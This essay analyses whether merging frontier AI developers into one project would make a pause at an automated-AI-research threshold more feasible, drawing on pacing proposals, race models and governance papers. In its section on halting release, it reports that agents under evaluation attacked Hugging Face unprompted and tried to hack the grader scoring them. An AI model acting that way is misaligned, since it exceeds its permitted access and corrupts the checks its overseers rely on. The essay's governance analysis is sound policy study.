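# Would a Single AI Project Be Better Able to Pause at a Dangerous Capability Threshold?

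## What a pause at a capability threshold is, and who could call one

In debates about artificial intelligence, a pause is a temporary halt to a specified activity, such as training new AI models or releasing them to the public. Some people want one now. Others would wait until AI reaches a particular level of ability, because a halt that comes too early may waste the time it gains. At present, several companies compete to build the most capable models, and each has reason to fear that pausing would let a rival overtake it. One proposed remedy is to put all the leading work under a single organisation, which would have no close rivals.

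The companies concerned are frontier developers, organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Consolidation means bringing the frontier development of a country, an alliance or the whole world under the control of one organisation, called a single project. The project's scope matters a good deal, because the only project in the United States may still have a competitor in China.

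A slowdown, or "pacing", is milder than a pause because development continues, but at a deliberately limited rate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described pacing as an approach in which training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

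### Halting training, internal use or release

A developer trains a model by running a very large calculation on thousands of specialised chips, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Once a version works, the company's own staff start using it, often before anyone outside can. The company then releases it to customers. A pause can apply to training, internal use or release, and the effects differ.

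A halt to release keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and careless customers, but it costs the developer revenue and leaves the public knowing less about what the best systems can do. It does little to slow research inside the company, where the model can keep writing code for its successor. It also doesn't prevent harm that starts inside the company. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei recounts that they also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance.

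Halting internal use affects the research itself. The mildest version is a required delay between training a new model and using it to build more capable ones. Amodei's November essay suggests a delay of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could then lengthen (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). As Amodei words the rule, it forbids using the new model to raise the capabilities of future ones, so a company could presumably still use it for safety work.

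Halting training prevents a stronger model from being created, which no limit on use can do. But staff can keep testing ideas at small scale with the models they already have, and new chips keep arriving. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused techniques and compute (computing hardware, and the calculation it performs) that speeds up progress once the halt ends. In November 2026, Anthropic put off its next big training run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would gain a matter of days, because research was continuing.

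Lifland's group would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research than block particular models when they cross a capability threshold. It would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and Lifland thinks that waiting for a threshold would leave it too late. Amodei also criticizes the conditional pause, but because he thinks a halt goes too far.

### Why automated research is the threshold people worry about

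A critical capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which the people responsible judge it unacceptably dangerous to continue without new safeguards. Two people may agree on what a system can do but disagree about whether it is too dangerous to continue. Developers have so far mostly set their own thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By the time of its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covered four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research and development.

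The last of these, automated AI research, is on the list because it could speed up everything else, even though research by itself hurts nobody. It means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing and training better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models, which in turn help build the next, comes in degrees. Amodei describes a range from routine jobs that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do the latter.

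Why should the far end of this range matter so much more than the middle? Part of the answer lies in a rule from computing known as Amdahl's law, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, applies to its own work. If AI makes a share p of the research process s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does three quarters of the work ten times faster, the whole goes about three times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole would go only four times faster, because people would still do the remaining quarter at the old pace. If AI does 99 per cent of the work, the limit is a hundred times faster. The limit disappears only when people have no work left to do, so automating the last few per cent could increase speed more than all the automation before it.

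Other limits would remain, especially compute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed and only the software improved. It argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months. A fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation may take months to train, but the paper argues that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could continue to do so. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, though it assumes that an old trend will hold in conditions nobody has seen. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, reports that some observers expect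 rapid acceleration and weaker human control, while others expect a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already use.

The second reason for choosing this threshold is that AI may become useful for safety work at about the same time. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. He says researchers can learn a great deal about this from current models, and that an extra year or two before the critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. There is some evidence that AI can also do safety research itself. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible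 results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Lifland expects that it would take many years, rather than a year or two, to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI doing much of the work. This disagreement matters more than any other for how large a lead a single project would need.

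### How far research is automated in late 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

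The change is starker on narrow tasks. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to work on is harder for the models. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64 per cent of the time. But those moments were picked because the human had chosen badly. Where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge rated the models' ideas higher only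 about 20 per cent of the time. Humans do a shrinking share of the work, and they still do best at the part that remains.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind lists both of its thresholds in this area, one for automating research and one for accelerating it, as not reached. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31 per cent.

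Within weeks, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

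These statements are partly compatible. AI can contribute a great deal to each model without making the whole process much faster if other steps stay slow, and Anthropic reports such a bottleneck in human review of code. The October report also came before most of the Gemini 4 releases, and an executive explaining strong results has an incentive to credit the technology he sells. Amodei's claim in September is harder to fit with the rest. He said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The fairest reading is that no company has reported crossing the threshold of full automation, that large parts of the work are already automated, and that the companies, which measure different things, disagree about how much the whole process has sped up.

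This may be resolved soon. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 23*, Anthropic says AI research could be fully automated as early as the first months of 2027, and OpenAI's date for an AI researcher that needs no human help is March 2028.

### The gaps between rivals, and the forms a single project could take

The leading American developers are a few months apart, and the order changes. Before Gemini 4 came out, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of regaining the top. By mid-November, DeepMind had released its four new models. A company's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. Today's leading company therefore has a lead of months at best, and it cannot be sure of keeping it.

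Chinese developers are some months behind the American ones. Estimates of the gap in resources are easier to find than estimates of the gap in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American compute at ten times China's and growing. Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), called access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, which is why it considers American export controls so important. But a tenfold advantage in chips doesn't establish how many months ahead America is, since a follower can copy methods and use its chips for fewer things.

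Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether the American lead is long enough to use for safety work instead of further capability gains. Amodei thinks it is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to a paraphrase in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lifland answers that it is nowhere near the many years he thinks necessary, and concludes that an agreement with China is likely to be required. Their disagreement is mainly about how much time safety work needs, and less about the size of the lead. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for seems long compared with a lead of some months, and his own plan includes trying to coordinate with China.

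Consolidation could happen in several ways, and each would leave different rivals. A government could take over the frontier work of its country's companies, or move their staff and compute into a national project. Officials could then call a pause, but foreign developers would continue their work. Companies could also merge, if competition law allowed it. That would end the domestic race but leave the decision to pause with directors who answer to shareholders.

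One company might pull far ahead, perhaps because it automated research first. This unplanned consolidation would be consolidation only in effect, because the other companies would still exist and the leader could stop freely only while it stayed ahead. An international project, run by several governments, could in principle be the only one in the world. If it included the United States and its allies but not China, it would be the alliance's only project and would face much the same rival as a national project does.

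### What any pause needs

Before anyone can call a pause, somebody has to notice that AI has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's conflicting statements in the autumn show how hard that could be, even for people with full access to the models. Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify in advance what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. Merging the developers would put all the evidence in one place, but it would also remove the rival companies whose measurements now offer some check on each other.

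A pause also needs someone with the authority to order it. A chief executive can halt work at one company, but in the United States nobody has a clear power to halt it at all of them. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial release, and Lifland agrees. The critic David Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the outside monitoring Amodei has arranged for Anthropic lacks the threat of serious government penalties, which is what makes bank supervision work. A single project would settle who has authority within its own territory, since one set of people could order the pause, but a law covering several companies could do so too.

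The developer must also be able to stop without losing too much ground to rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI voiced its own worries about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), so the concern is not confined to one firm. The case for consolidation is strongest here, because a project with no domestic rivals can't fall behind them by stopping. Whether it could also pause without a foreign rival overtaking it depends on the size of its lead.

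Finally, whoever has the authority to pause and can bear the consequences must choose to do it. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Karpf doubts that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest can ever align, and points out that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Removing competitors would take away one motive for continuing, but money, prestige and military advantage would remain as motives. The people in charge might also look at the evidence and sincerely conclude that the danger was small.

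## The argument that one project can stop where several cannot

Several authors have argued that consolidation would make a pause possible, though they want different kinds of project. For a project that would be the only one in its country, their argument amounts to this:

1. When AI reaches a critical capability threshold, developers will need some time to make the next step safe.
2. A developer that stops for longer than its lead loses its place to a rival, and a developer that fears this won't stop for long.
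3. Nobody can rely on competing companies to stop together, whether through an agreement or a law.
4. Consolidation removes the domestic rivals, so the project can stop for as long as it is ahead of the nearest foreign developer.
5. That lead is at least as long as the time that safety requires.
6. The people in charge would spend the lead on safety.

Therefore a single national project would pause at the threshold, and several competing companies would not.

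If the first five premises are true, the project could stop, but only the sixth gives any reason to think it would. Hardly anyone disputes that a merger removes domestic rivals. People disagree about whether companies could stop together without merging, whether the lead is long enough, and whether anyone would choose to use it to pause.

### The race and the proposed remedy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project has reason to hurry and spend less on safety when it fears a rival will overtake it, even if all the projects would prefer that everyone took more care. He thought the danger grew with the number of projects and the closeness of the race, so he expected it to fall if projects combined into fewer coalitions. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists slower progress and more sharing of safety ideas among the benefits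 he saw in collaboration.

The guide adds that the winner has to live with the AI it builds, so competition should make developers less careful than they would like to be, but not completely careless. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in the guide, doubted that safety and capability are always opposed, because customers may reward companies that behave well. If so, the pressure to keep going is too weak to support the argument, at least for risks that customers can see.

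Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to the United States in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared a two-year lead over China with a two-month one. With two months, he thought, America would have no margin for safety and would race through the period in which AI automates AI research. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the automation period or by moving a large share of its compute to safety research.

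In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argued that this would take a government project because American companies would have to coordinate to use the US lead to pause, and competition could push all of them to keep going. He expected them to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture under defence contracts. He also considered regulation but thought it would be too slow. His example is a government deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when the safety measurements are ambiguous and, according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it.

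Aschenbrenner allowed that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly. Brundage had argued years earlier that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is a long series of small steps. The case for putting one group in command therefore depends partly on how much automated research speeds up AI development, which is still unsettled.

Aschenbrenner wants a project that wins the race and can slow down briefly on the way, rather than one that pauses for long. In *Superalignment*, another essay in the series, he says he has argued strongly against an AI pause. He thinks the need to keep out foreign spies is almost enough reason by itself to merge the companies, so safety delays aren't his main motive. He also admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of the essays, argues that he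 never gives a pause adequate consideration and is too pessimistic about international collaboration.

### Two months alone, eight months together

Suppose that one American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best developer in China. These numbers are invented, but they are roughly in line with present gaps. The company reaches the threshold and halts training, while everyone else continues at the usual pace. About two months later, its American rival reaches the threshold too. If all the American developers halt together, about eight months pass before the Chinese developer reaches it.

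The company could make the time last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. If it develops at a fraction s of its rival's pace, a lead of L months lasts

L / (1 − s) months.

If the leader slowed to half speed, a two-month lead would last four months and an eight-month lead would last sixteen. But in those sixteen months, it would still make eight months' worth of progress past the point where it wanted to be careful.

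Merging the American developers is one way to get from two months to eight. A law requiring them all to stop would have the same effect, as would an agreement between them, if competition law allowed it and they kept to it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, suggests a central body whose approval any company would need before training a significantly more capable model. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*.

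The government needn't own a company to stop it, either. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a private developer whose host government could shut down its work on more advanced models until it met safety standards. The company and the government could each halt the work, so a pause would require only one of them to act. Bostrom takes no position on whether one such company would be better than several, but he points out that if one of several companies declines to build a harmful but profitable product, another may build it instead.

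The real advantage of a merger is that a single project needs only one decision to stop, whereas a halt by several companies fails if any one of them breaks it. If four companies each had an 80 per cent chance of complying, and their decisions were independent, all four would comply only about 41 per cent of the time. In practice the decisions would be linked, and the true figure could be much higher if the companies could see each other complying or if the penalty for cheating were severe. But merging does not in itself make the project more likely to decide correctly, and if the project carries on, it will have the companies' combined compute.

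America could also extend its lead over China without merging its AI projects. Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to stop Chinese developers from evading export controls and from using "distillation", training a model on the answers of a better one. In the example, this would lengthen the American lead from eight months to between 12 and 24, but the leading company could still stop for only two months unless its American rivals stopped too.

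Whether any of these figures is enough depends on what the time is for. Aschenbrenner's three-month delay to a training run and his six-month delay would both fit into eight months, but neither would fit into two. The two-year lead he hopes for is three times the eight-month lead in the example. If safety takes the many years that Lifland expects, consolidation would lengthen the possible pause from two months to eight, which would still be far too short. A pause of many years would require China's cooperation, and the size of the American lead would then matter much less.

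### What a merger does to the lead

In the example, a merger leaves the American lead at eight months. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger could lengthen the lead, because a project with all the Western compute might develop AI faster than any one company could. Oddly, speeding up early would then give America more time to stop later.

Suppose that the leading American company is 12 months from the threshold and China is 20 months from it. If a merged project could get there in nine months, the lead at the threshold would rise from eight months to eleven. China would still arrive in month 20, so the three extra months would be taken from the time before the threshold. That is an improvement if researchers can do more for safety once they have the more capable models to work with. Hadshar and Davidson think that safety work is particularly valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and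 the arrival of superintelligence. But people preparing laws, tests or defences would have three fewer months to do so before the threshold.

China might also respond by merging its own developers. If it then reached the threshold in month 17, the American lead would be back to eight months, and the world would have three months less before a second country reached the threshold. If reorganisation also delayed the American project until month 11, the lead would be only six months, shorter than if nobody had merged. Hadshar and Davidson don't estimate any of these quantities, but they give reasons to expect effects in both directions. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. China might turn out to be better at centralising than America. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which the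 supply of advanced chips depends on.

Aschenbrenner's own account of China partly supports these doubts. He expected electric power and construction to limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and he thought China could build faster than America. Pooling the companies' existing chips would do little to offset that advantage. He thought American research was well ahead, and that this lead might soon be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he also thought China could steal the research or the finished model, which would erase the lead whatever the companies did.

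Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason to merge, since he doubts a private company could keep out Chinese intelligence. Hadshar and Davidson are less sure. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer separate security systems and more government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China would try harder and perhaps sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies, though they say they aren't experts on this.

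A merger might not end domestic racing either, because teams inside the project could compete with one another, though presumably for less than their employer's survival. A merger would also remove some useful competition. Rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might already have limited the harmful part of the race, in which case a merger would achieve less than a comparison with today's companies suggests.

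Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a single project would be more willing to pause, even if it could pause for longer. If the government had merged the companies to beat China, it might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead. Aschenbrenner's essays show how this could happen. He wants America to have a lead big enough to give it time for safety work, but he also argues that a lead of only months could be decisive in a military conflict. An official who believed the second claim would have a reason to refuse almost any delay.

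*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on racing to build superintelligence, makes a broader version of this objection. Countries have a motive to race if the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this. The paper argues that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. One reason is that if China's leaders expected a decisive American advantage, they would be unlikely to wait while America paused for eight months to make sure its AI was safe. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both consider that the country that is behind might attack its rival's project rather than accept defeat.

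Bostrom observed that a project with no competitors may still race if it doesn't know it has none. He suggested that the Allies built the atomic bomb so quickly because they wrongly believed Germany might be close to having one. He also imagined an AI project that discovers, after years of expensive work, that a completely different approach would be somewhat safer. He wanted such a project to reliably abandon its progress, but thought it would be hard to build an institution willing to do that on uncertain evidence. Merging companies wouldn't make this easier, and a bigger project would have more progress to abandon.

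Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. They tentatively think it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, and they doubt that it would do much to reduce the risk of AI taking over. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if China lacks the compute to keep up or if America merges its companies unusually efficiently. America's present advantage in compute makes it more than a remote possibility that China could not keep up. That would strengthen the case that a national project could pause for longer, but it would not show that the project's leaders would want to.

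### A project with no rivals anywhere

The argument is different if the project is the only one in the world. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international body that would be the only one allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of compute. Member states would ban training runs above that limit everywhere else. They suggested a limit of 10^24 calculations, based on the frontier models of the time. Cloud-computing companies would block runs above the limit, and export controls would keep advanced chips away from countries that refused to join or broke the rules.

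With no lawful competitor, the consortium wouldn't need a lead and could stop for years if its members were willing. It also wouldn't need an enemy to justify its work, so it would avoid the political difficulty that a project built to beat China would face. Under the proposal, it would begin by building models about as capable as existing ones and trying to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. Staff who wanted a pause would no longer have to argue for missing a deadline, because the project would halt unless somebody could show that it was safe to continue.

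The argument now depends on the ban. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that also includes MAGIC, relies on a global cap on compute to keep the consortium out of a race. If a country or company secretly broke the cap, the race would resume. The consortium could then stop only until the cheater caught up, and it might not know how long that would take.

A long pause would also get harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that developers may learn to build advanced models with less compute, and they would lower the limit over time to compensate, but inspectors would then have to monitor more computers. In 2023 they cited an estimate that perhaps thirty organisations worldwide could assemble enough chips for a leading model. If a pause lasted many years while algorithms improved, inspectors might have to track far more organisations.

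A more basic problem with using MAGIC to argue for consolidation is that governments able to enforce the ban could presumably also make several developers pause without merging them, since the ban is what stops everyone else. The consortium would still give researchers somewhere to study dangerous models while development elsewhere was halted, and countries would have a reason to join because members would share the benefits. These are reasons to have a joint research body alongside a worldwide pause, but they don't show that the pause depends on it.

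Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether such an arrangement is politically feasible. Aschenbrenner thinks an international safety treaty would be unstable, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. His objection applies to MAGIC at least as strongly as to a pause agreed between separate national projects. A project could also become the world's only one without a treaty. In one scenario in *Superintelligence*, a front-runner uses a six-month lead to establish itself as the sole authority in the world, which gives its researchers unlimited time to make AI safe. That would solve the problem of rivals by creating the extreme concentration of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson most.

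### Who would say that the threshold had been reached

Hadshar and Davidson also warn that a merger would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. An engineer at one company can now compare a rival's published results with what their own models do, and may notice if the rival is playing down a danger. After a merger, most of the people who could make that comparison would work for the project.

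The project's security rules could also make it harder for researchers to warn that a model is dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC's scientists work in separate compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and stay out of similar work after leaving. Aschenbrenner expects a government project to monitor its core researchers constantly and give them less freedom to leave. Under rules like these, a researcher who thought a model had crossed the threshold might have seen only part of the evidence. They would risk prison if they told the public, and might never work in the field again if they resigned.

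Rivals are far from ideal judges. A company that is behind gains if the leader stops, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger, which gives the leader an excuse to ignore its warnings. Several companies could also spend weeks arguing about whose measurements to trust. Aschenbrenner's answer to divided judgement is a single chain of command, with people at the top who treat approving the next generation of AI as seriously as a military operation. If a warning reached them in the morning, they could halt every large training run in the country that afternoon. Saving a few weeks could matter a good deal when AI research is moving quickly.

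But a quick decision helps only if the warning reaches the project's leaders and they take it seriously. Leaders who set the project's deadlines could dismiss a warning as quickly as they could act on it, and no outsider would know enough to object. For a secret project in a race with China, dismissal seems a greater danger than delay, because the project's leaders would be under pressure to find the evidence unconvincing.

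A single project could preserve some independent judgement internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a separate risk-monitoring team and a board with binding authority over new training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation might slow safety research and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. These laboratories could repeat each other's tests without competing for customers. But they would still answer to the same authority, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances. A single project would have to keep choosing to let others check it, because it would have no competitors doing so for the sake of their own survival.

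## Mathematical models of races and the decision to stop

Economists and philosophers have explored races like these in small mathematical models, in which two or more players each decide how much risk to take. These models can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is, because modelers choose most of the numbers. In the models, a longer lead makes a race safer only under some assumptions.

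### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them.

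Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it accepted defeat, its expected payoff would be s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

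s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead and e is the follower's enmity. A leader can be careful if its rival is far behind or doesn't much mind losing.

A merger could change both the lead and the enmity. In an invented example, the leading American company is 0.2 ahead of an American rival whose enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The two then merge, and the nearest competitor is now a Chinese developer 0.3 behind. Suppose national rivalry gives that developer an enmity of 0.9. The lead has grown by half but enmity has grown by 80 per cent, so the merged project chooses a safety level of only 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

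This result depends on the merger making China more hostile. Before the merger, the American leader already had to stay ahead of the Chinese developer, which was 0.3 behind. If the Chinese developer's enmity had been 0.9 all along, the leader could never have chosen a safety level above 0.33, and removing the American rival would have changed nothing. A much longer lead would reverse the result. If the merger raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.8, the project could choose a safety level of at least 0.8 however hostile China became, because enmity can't exceed 1 in the model.

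Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk and because joint projects may reduce enmity. If enmity is 1 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives an 83 per cent chance of disaster with five teams and 67 per cent with two. However, extra teams can sometimes make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

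In the model, a team with no rivals anywhere would choose total safety, because the model assumes that every team knows how dangerous its AI is and wants to avoid a disaster. It leaves out managers who underestimate the danger and ministers who have promised results by a certain date. It can therefore show that competition makes a careful team less careful than it would like to be, but not that a single project would be careful.

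### When a longer lead makes the follower reckless

In the 2013 model, a longer lead never increases the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between countries, found that it sometimes does. In its model, two countries are learning about a risky technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each round. A country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A country at the highest level can deploy safely. A disaster lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a country's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

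A country that is one level behind has only its riskiest version to deploy. In one of the paper's examples, each attempt to deploy that version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the country waited until it caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance. It will wait if losing would be tolerable or if its inferior version has little chance of winning. Otherwise it will deploy straight away. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster. In that case, the race is more dangerous when one country is ahead than when the two are tied.

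So if consolidation lengthened the American lead, the effect would depend on how far behind China ended up. China might stop trying if it were hopelessly behind, but if it were only moderately behind, it might deploy systems it didn't understand, which would give an American project that had planned to pause a new reason not to. We can't tell from the model how many months separate these cases. The model also assumes that each country sees exactly how much the other knows, which would make such a gamble easier to anticipate than it would be in reality.

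Stafford and colleagues also modeled a race with three racers. At intermediate levels of enmity, two joint leaders and one follower can be safer than either a single leader with two followers or a three-way tie. This is a reason to doubt that a lone leader is always the safest arrangement, but it doesn't test the effect of a merger, because all three racers stay in the race.

They also find that safety research can increase the total risk if it makes a dangerous technology just safe enough to tempt people into using it. In one example with fairly low enmity, both countries deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the follower holds back until it catches up, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Research that reduced the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster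 more likely overall. A project could make the same mistake if it ended its pause at the first sign of progress on safety.

The size of the gap between leader and follower also affects whether they can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this deal can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap. A longer lead might therefore help a country pause alone but make it harder to persuade its rival to pause too.

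### Choosing whether to pause

In the models so far, the players choose how much risk to take while racing. *The Manhattan Trap* treats holding back as a separate choice. In its example, two countries get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 10 is better than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, since 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did.

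With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint has a payoff of 10. If the payoff were only 3, the threshold would be one in two. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for ranking the outcomes in this order, mainly because a race could lead to war, loss of control over AI or the end of democracy. It doesn't estimate how much better mutual restraint would be.

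The paper also describes a case in which a government would build superintelligence despite the risk. In this example, America expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If America thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it builds. Merging American companies would not change this calculation unless it changed one of the two probabilities.

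*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2013 model to two countries that either race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe, but it can still win, so "pausing" here resembles slow and careful development more than a complete halt.

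Their formulas show how a lead could affect the decision. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, a safe defeat is worth nothing, and capability largely determines who wins. If the countries are evenly matched, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, as in the trust dilemma. If one country is instead far enough ahead to have a 90 per cent chance of winning when both race, it does better by pausing whatever its rival does, even though its chance of winning falls to about 67 per cent if the rival races. The rival does better by racing, because that raises its chance from 10 to about 33 per cent.

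The overall chance of catastrophe in this second case is about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both countries race and zero if both pause. This model supports the consolidation argument more strongly than the others do, because a long lead makes the leader willing as well as able to slow down. But the same lead removes the follower's reason to reciprocate, so two evenly matched countries that trusted each other would do better.

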